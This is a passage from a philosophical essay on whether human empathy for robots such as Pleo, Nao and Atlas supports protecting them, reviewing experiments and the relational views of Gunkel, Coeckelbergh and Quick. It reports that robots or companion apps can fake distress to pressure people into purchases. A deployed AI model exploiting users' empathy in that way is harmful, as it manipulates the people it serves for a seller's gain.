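The Pleo experiment lends this reply some support, because cruelty to robots can blunt people's compassion only if robots arouse it, and the experiment suggests that they do. But it doesn't show that the response fades with repeated exposure, or that people who have got used to a robot's whimpering would care less about a dog's. Surgeons get used to cutting people open without becoming indifferent to pain. Selinger makes a similar point about violent video games, which most people seem to keep separate from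 real life. Darling calls the evidence on games inconclusive. She also doesn't know whether violence towards lifelike robots trains people to be cruel or gives them a harmless outlet, in which case a ban could do harm.

People do hurt robots. In one of Christoph Bartneck's earlier studies, which Darling and colleagues summarise, participants asked to hit a robot struck it fewer times if it behaved intelligently. Since they were following instructions, they may have acted as much from obedience as from cruelty.

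Seeing a robot as alive does not always make people kinder to it. Children in a Japanese shopping mall, unprompted, blocked a robot's path, insulted it and sometimes kicked and punched it. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 of them, aged five to nine. Most saw the robot as humanlike and about half thought it could perceive what they were doing, but they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed the abuse.

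Adults also misbehave toward robots. *Too good to be true* (2024) compared how people reacted to a human and to Nao, a small humanoid robot, in the same role. Twenty-one people stole cookies from the robot and nine touched it uninvited, eight of whom repeatedly pressed its power button. Nobody did anything like this to the human. When the robot told them to stop, two people quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more. People seem to apply different rules to robots and humans, which is evidence against the cruelty premise, but only weak evidence because the researchers did not observe how the participants behaved afterwards.

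These cases also make it harder to argue from empathy to law. Darling's workshop participants needed no law to stop them from hurting a Pleo. A law would mainly affect people who feel little for the robot or enjoy its distress, and the average reaction in an experiment is weak evidence about them.

### Robots that act hurt

The same empathy can be used against people, by getting them to give up something they want. In another version of Wieringa's robot-shaking experiment, participants could do a boring task or put it off by shaking a robot. heise online reports that most had no problem shaking an unresponsive robot, but chose the boring task as soon as the robot made miserable noises.

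Wieringa worries that companies will exploit people's empathy for robots. A firm could sell a robot pet that needs feeding, like the 1990s Tamagotchi, and charge real money for the food. She wants governments to regulate whether and when robots and chatbots may fake emotions, but she opposes a complete ban because simulated emotion might be useful in therapy.

Attachment can also be physically dangerous. Darling (2015), in *Who's Johnny?*, warns against encouraging people to anthropomorphise bomb-disposal and rescue robots, whose purpose is to take risks in place of people. Her experiment with Frank suggests that introducing such machines without names or life stories is a partial remedy. A law that treated them as possible victims of abuse would encourage people to anthropomorphise them.

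Darling's later statements focus more on protecting people from manipulation. Selinger asked her about a robot vacuum cleaner that coughs and tells the family it will die unless they buy an upgrade. Darling called the problem urgent and said that consumer protection law should address it before designers learn to make such robots compelling. In a more recent lecture, covered by Duke Sanford, she said that some companion apps had already used emotional cues to sell upgrades, and that only regulation could solve the problem because "no one else has an incentive to do anything".

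Darling has not rejected her earlier proposal. In *The New Breed* she writes that she wants evidence of whether robots change people's behaviour to guide the rules on violence towards robots, but that research may never settle the question and lawmakers may follow their emotions anyway. Under Wieringa's approach, lawmakers could instead restrict the whimpering rather than the kicking. But that could remove a way to protect robots. People attack delivery robots in the US, and heise online suggests that a few snivelling sounds might make the attackers stop.

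## Does empathy show that a robot can be wronged?

A viewer who winces when someone strangles a Pleo might interpret that reaction in three ways. It could be evidence that the Pleo has some morally relevant property, such as the ability to suffer. It could help give the Pleo moral status, whether or not the Pleo has any such property. Or it could be evidence only about the viewer.

Empathy is evidence of suffering only if it tracks suffering, as a thermometer's reading tracks a patient's temperature. Testing this would require some robots that suffer, others that only seem to, and an independent way of telling them apart. Neither Pleo experiment had this, and nobody knows how to set it up. Wieringa's study even suggests that empathy doesn't track suffering, since people's guilt depended on the robot's noises. We have better evidence that animals suffer, because a dog's whimper comes from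 a nervous system much like ours, whereas a Pleo's designers made it whimper to endear it to people.

If empathy helps to create moral status, the experiments need not show anything about the Pleo's internal states. They would have to show that people relate to robots in whatever way confers status, and it is unclear whether sweating for a minute while watching a video counts. Someone would also have to argue that relating to a thing in this way gives it moral status, because no experiment can show that.

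The conclusion about the viewer needs the fewest assumptions, because the experiments measured viewers' reactions. But it doesn't rule out that the robot matters morally too.

### Gunkel's four positions

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, is probably the best-known defender of the view that relations matter more to moral status than inner properties do. His trilogy on the subject consists of *The Machine Question* (2012), *Robot Rights* (2018) and *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023).

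In *Robot Rights* and a related article, *The Other Question*, Gunkel distinguishes "Can robots have rights?", which is about what robots are and whether they could qualify, from "Should robots have rights?", which is about what people ought to do. People often confuse the two. He takes the distinction from David Hume, who complained that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how.

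The two questions allow four combinations of answers. People who see robots as mere tools usually say robots cannot have rights and therefore should not have them. Others say robots could qualify for rights, for example by becoming conscious, and should have them when they do. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson accepts that people could build robots with a claim to moral status but thinks people should not build them. Gunkel places Darling in the remaining position, because she thinks robots feel nothing but the law should protect some of them.

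He has three objections to Darling's proposal. It relies on feelings, which differ from person to person, and her "we" leaves it unclear whose feelings count. It still derives an "ought" from an "is", although the "is" is now how the robot appears to people. And it protects robots for people's sake, so it still treats the robot as a means to human moral health.

The complaint about feelings is good, since the Pleo experiments found only average reactions. The complaint about instruments is weaker, because if robots feel nothing and have no other claim on us, there is nothing wrong with protecting them for people's sake, as we do historic buildings. Gunkel's objection succeeds only if robots might matter for their own sake, which is the point in dispute.

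### The relational view

Gunkel instead proposes a relational view, in which a being's moral status depends on how we encounter and relate to it rather than primarily on its inner properties. He draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought ethics begins when another person's face makes a demand on us, before we have worked out who or what the other is. Levinas was writing about humans, but Gunkel extends the idea to robots. He says we first meet "a mess of anonymous others who intrude on us" and must respond before we know anything about them.

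Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) argue that the main Western theories of ethics derive what we ought to do from what a being is, and that the relational approach reverses this order. Loh and Loh (2023), in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, similarly summarise a recent chapter by Gunkel as arguing that the question of robots' status has less to do with robots than with whom people include when they say "we".

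Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, puts more weight on experience. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, he drops the requirement to know what a robot really is and looks instead at how its features appear to us within a particular relationship and the society around it. Coeckelbergh (2015) adds that this approach can explain why people sometimes reason about machines in one way and experience them in another. For example, a viewer may pity a Pleo while insisting that it feels nothing. But the Media Equation explains this too, without implying anything about the Pleo's moral status.

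Rosenthal-von der Pütten's work is only indirectly connected to this argument, which comes from Levinas and does not depend on her results. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020), an empirical paper Gunkel co-wrote, does cite the first Pleo experiment. It uses the experiment to support the Media Equation against Bartneck's finding that people are less inhibited about harming robots than humans, and contrasts the soft toy used there with the plainly mechanical robots in the new study.

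### Do people think robots deserve protection?

Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel showed each of 160 online participants one of five videos. Four featured a Boston Dynamics robot, either the dog-like Spot or the humanoid Atlas. The robot either demonstrated an ability, such as opening a door, or tried to do something while a person mistreated it, for instance by hitting it with a hockey stick. The fifth video showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner that nobody harmed. The researchers excluded participants who saw the Roomba video from the analyses of mind attribution and protection, which left 129 people.

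The researchers expected viewers to attribute more of a mind to the robots that people harmed, but the study did not find this effect. Earlier experiments had found it even for corpses. If the effect is real, it is another reason to distrust mind attribution as evidence, since attacking a corpse doesn't give it experiences.

Viewers rated Spot as more conscious than Atlas (3.45 versus 2.72 on a seven-point scale), but they thought the harmed Atlas deserved more protection than the harmed Spot. Küster and colleagues conclude that people's judgements of a robot's moral status may be partly independent of whether they think it is conscious, and that this "lends experimental credibility" to relational ethics. They call the result preliminary.

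The mismatch between perceived consciousness and protection is also less striking than the averages suggest. Spot's lead in consciousness came from the videos without harm. Atlas's lead in protection came from the videos with harm, where the two robots did not differ significantly in consciousness. When both robots were treated the same way, then, viewers did not give more protection to the one they considered less conscious. Each combination of robot and treatment also had only one video, so any other difference between the clips could have influenced the ratings.

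The pain ratings are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. On average, viewers rated the capacity to feel pain at 1.75 for Spot and 1.50 for Atlas, where 1 meant "strongly disagree". Most of them evidently did not think the robots could feel pain, but they still thought Atlas deserved more protection when someone harmed it than when nobody did. However, the researchers did not ask for whose sake viewers wanted to protect it. A viewer could agree that Atlas deserves protection because bullying is ugly or sets a bad example. Those reasons imply only an indirect duty, so such agreement is not evidence that Atlas is a moral patient.

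Bartneck and Keijsers used a much better-matched pair of victims. The studio Corridor Digital had made a spoof video of people abusing an Atlas robot by filming a human actor and replacing him with a computer-generated robot. It gave the researchers both versions, so they could show identical abuse of a human and a robot. They cut each version into 14 clips of abuse, from insults to gunfire, and two clips in which the victim fights back.

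The researchers recruited 166 people online and excluded 39 who found the clips unrealistic or had already seen them. Of the remaining 127 participants, 59 watched the human and 68 watched the robot. They rated each act on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". The abuse scored 2.40 on average when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not significant.

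This similarity is fairly informative, unlike the one in the brain-imaging experiment. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from abuse of the robot being 0.1 points less acceptable than abuse of the human to nearly 0.4 points more acceptable. But each participant saw only one kind of victim, so someone who watched 14 clips of people bullying a robot may well have judged them by the standards for treating robots. If the researchers had asked whether it is worse to shoot a man or a robot, very few participants would have said the two were equally bad.

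Bartneck and Keijsers had predicted no difference, partly because of Rosenthal-von der Pütten's brain-imaging experiment, which they cite for "similar neurological responses" to the abuse of humans and robots. That description again leaves out the stronger response to the abused human.

When the victim fought back, however, participants found retaliation more acceptable from the human (3.74) than from the robot (2.99), apparently because the same blows seemed more abusive coming from a robot. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but don't have an equal right to defend themselves, which is roughly the way many people think about animals.

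They also consider whether participants saw the robot as humanlike or simply thought that bullying is wrong whoever the victim is. They prefer the first explanation, because participants judged the human and the robot differently once the victim fought back. But this difference seems to count against that explanation, since participants who saw the robot as a humanlike victim should have been more willing to let it defend itself. The results fit at least as well with the view that abuse reflects badly on the abuser. Participants also filled in a questionnaire on mind attribution, which could have helped settle the matter, but the paper reports only that the scale was reliable.

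### Is empathy already a moral response?

Both studies describe what people think about mistreating robots. In *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, Quick (2022) argues that people who empathise with a robot thereby owe it something. Quick takes the term "empathy" from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the inside, where empathising means perceiving another as having experiences. For example, we usually see that a crying man is sad without inferring it.

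Quick's argument has four premises. What people feel for a robot is as genuine as what they feel for a human, even if the robot feels nothing. The experience of meeting "an experiencing Other" is also the same in both cases. When people see an action as intentional, they see it as coming from such an Other. And whatever people perceive as an experiencing Other is due at least minimal moral consideration. Quick concludes that empathy is already an ethical engagement with the robot. Quick cites the brain-imaging experiment once, in a list of studies that suggest people can feel empathy or sympathy for robots.

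The premise that genuine feelings can have a mistaken object is surely right, since people really do grieve for characters in novels. The last premise is the problem, because we can't always judge how to treat something by how it appears. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we have measured them. A carpenter who goes by the ruler takes account of both how the lines look and what they measure, and knows to act on the measurement.

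A reviewer raised a similar worry about a person who fears a monster in the closet but knows it isn't there. Quick replies that overcoming that fear is practice in courage, whereas overcoming the perception of a robot as feeling is practice in dehumanisation, the habit of denying others' experience. But this argument relies on the habit's effect on the person who has it, so, like Kant's argument about dogs, it supports only an indirect duty.

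Quick also accepts that someone who sees a robot as a mere object and treats it as one commits no moral failure. Kicking a robot would then be wrong only if the person kicking it feels something for it, which would be strange if the robot were the one wronged.

### Objections to the relational view

The distress people felt when they saw a robot abused in the Pleo experiments does not show that the abuse wronged the robot. Many people also feel distress at the sight of surgery, even when the surgery does not wrong the patient.

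Relationists can answer that their opponents have the same problem, since "it can suffer" doesn't entail "we ought not to hurt it" either. That is true, but their opponents can fill the gap with the premise that suffering is bad for whoever suffers, which hardly anyone doubts. Relationists need the premise that we owe something to whatever we encounter as an Other, and people who doubt that robots matter have no reason to accept it. Also, if the "ought" really comes before any facts, as relationists claim, then facts about how people rate videos of Spot can't support it, and it is hard to see how an experiment could make relational ethics more credible.

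Empathy also depends on a robot's looks and sounds, which manufacturers choose. Gunkel can reply that his view concerns encounters in general and doesn't tie moral status to measured pity. But if encounters with robots matter morally, a company still seems to create moral claims by designing robots that affect people more.

Gunkel objects to Darling's view because people respond to robots differently, but this variation also seems to be a problem for relationism. If moral status depends on how people relate to a being, it seems to change when the people do. Many slaveholders felt little for the people they enslaved, but they owed them no less because of it. A relationist can fairly reply that appeals to a being's properties did not prevent slavery, and that slavery's defenders often claimed that enslaved people lacked reason or felt less pain. But those claims were false, and we can say so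 only because there were facts about enslaved people that slaveholders could get wrong.

Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, turns another of Gunkel's complaints against him. If robots get moral standing from how humans relate to them, Sætra asks, have we moved past human chauvinism or only put "a new dress on it"? Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, also argues that Gunkel's approach is anthropocentric, because humans do the assessing case by case, and that it gives too little guidance about what to do. Humans make the assessments under any human theory of ethics, so that alone is not much of an objection. It is more serious if human responses also determine whether a robot has moral standing. Under a theory based on sentience, humans assess whether a crab feels pain, but the crab's pain doesn't depend on their assessment.

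The strongest motivation for the relational view is that sentience is hard to detect. Philosophers disagree about which properties matter, and nobody can observe another being's experience directly. The philosopher John Danaher thinks these problems can be overcome, as he wrote on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). Vincent Müller's *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021) also rejects the relational turn, but grants that our uncertainty about the moral status of others raises problems. Uncertainty may be a reason to be careful with a being that might suffer, but it is not a reason to think that the being's status depends on us, just as a doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis does not mean that the doctor decides whether the patient is ill.

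Some critics think the whole discussion is a mistake. *Debunking Robot Rights* argues that machines are not the kind of thing that anyone could grant or deny rights, and that talk of robot rights hides the harm companies do with machines. The second point may be true in some cases, but it doesn't settle whether a robot could be a moral patient.

One can also call for treating robots respectfully without granting them rights. On this view, people should never drop all respect for the integrity of other beings, natural or artificial, in any area of life, but they owe this restraint to themselves and one another. The position avoids most of the objections above because it makes no claim about the robot's own status. Work in legal philosophy also draws on Rosenthal-von der Pütten's research here, though it uses her 2018 study with Krämer and Herrmann of robots' emotional body language rather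 than the Pleo experiments. That study supports only the observation that people tend to treat humanoid robots as more than tools.

### Two robots, one whimper

Suppose two robots run the same program on the same hardware, and the same processes occur in both when someone strikes them. One whimpers, but the other is silent because someone has unplugged its loudspeaker.

People will almost certainly feel sorrier for the robot that whimpers than for the silent one. Anyone who treats empathy as evidence should disregard that difference after learning how the robots work. If the whimper is a sign of suffering, the silent robot is suffering too, and if it isn't, neither robot is. A theory based on sentience likewise implies that striking them wrongs both or neither. Someone who worries only about the person doing the striking can treat the cases differently, because getting used to ignoring whimpers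 may be worse for people's character.

On Quick's account, people owe consideration to any robot they perceive as having feelings. Two bystanders could therefore have different obligations to the same robot. Plugging in a loudspeaker could also give a robot a moral claim, if the sound led people to perceive it as having feelings.

Coeckelbergh's version can handle the case better. The wider context of our relationship with the robots includes our knowledge that they are alike inside, so we might come to treat them alike. But then their moral status depends on their inner workings, as it does in the theory based on sentience. Gunkel could say instead that both robots confront us as Others, whether or not they whimper. But then his argument no longer depends on empathy, and it becomes hard to explain why a toaster doesn't confront us as an Other too.

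In a human version of the case, which happens very occasionally, a patient regains consciousness during an operation while a muscle relaxant still paralyses her. She may be in as much pain as a patient who screams, but she can't make a sound, and the surgeon feels no pity because he notices nothing. If a monitor then shows that she is awake and in pain, he has an urgent new reason to stop, because he now knows about her pain. A relationist can point out that he already related to her as a person, but he did so before the discovery too.
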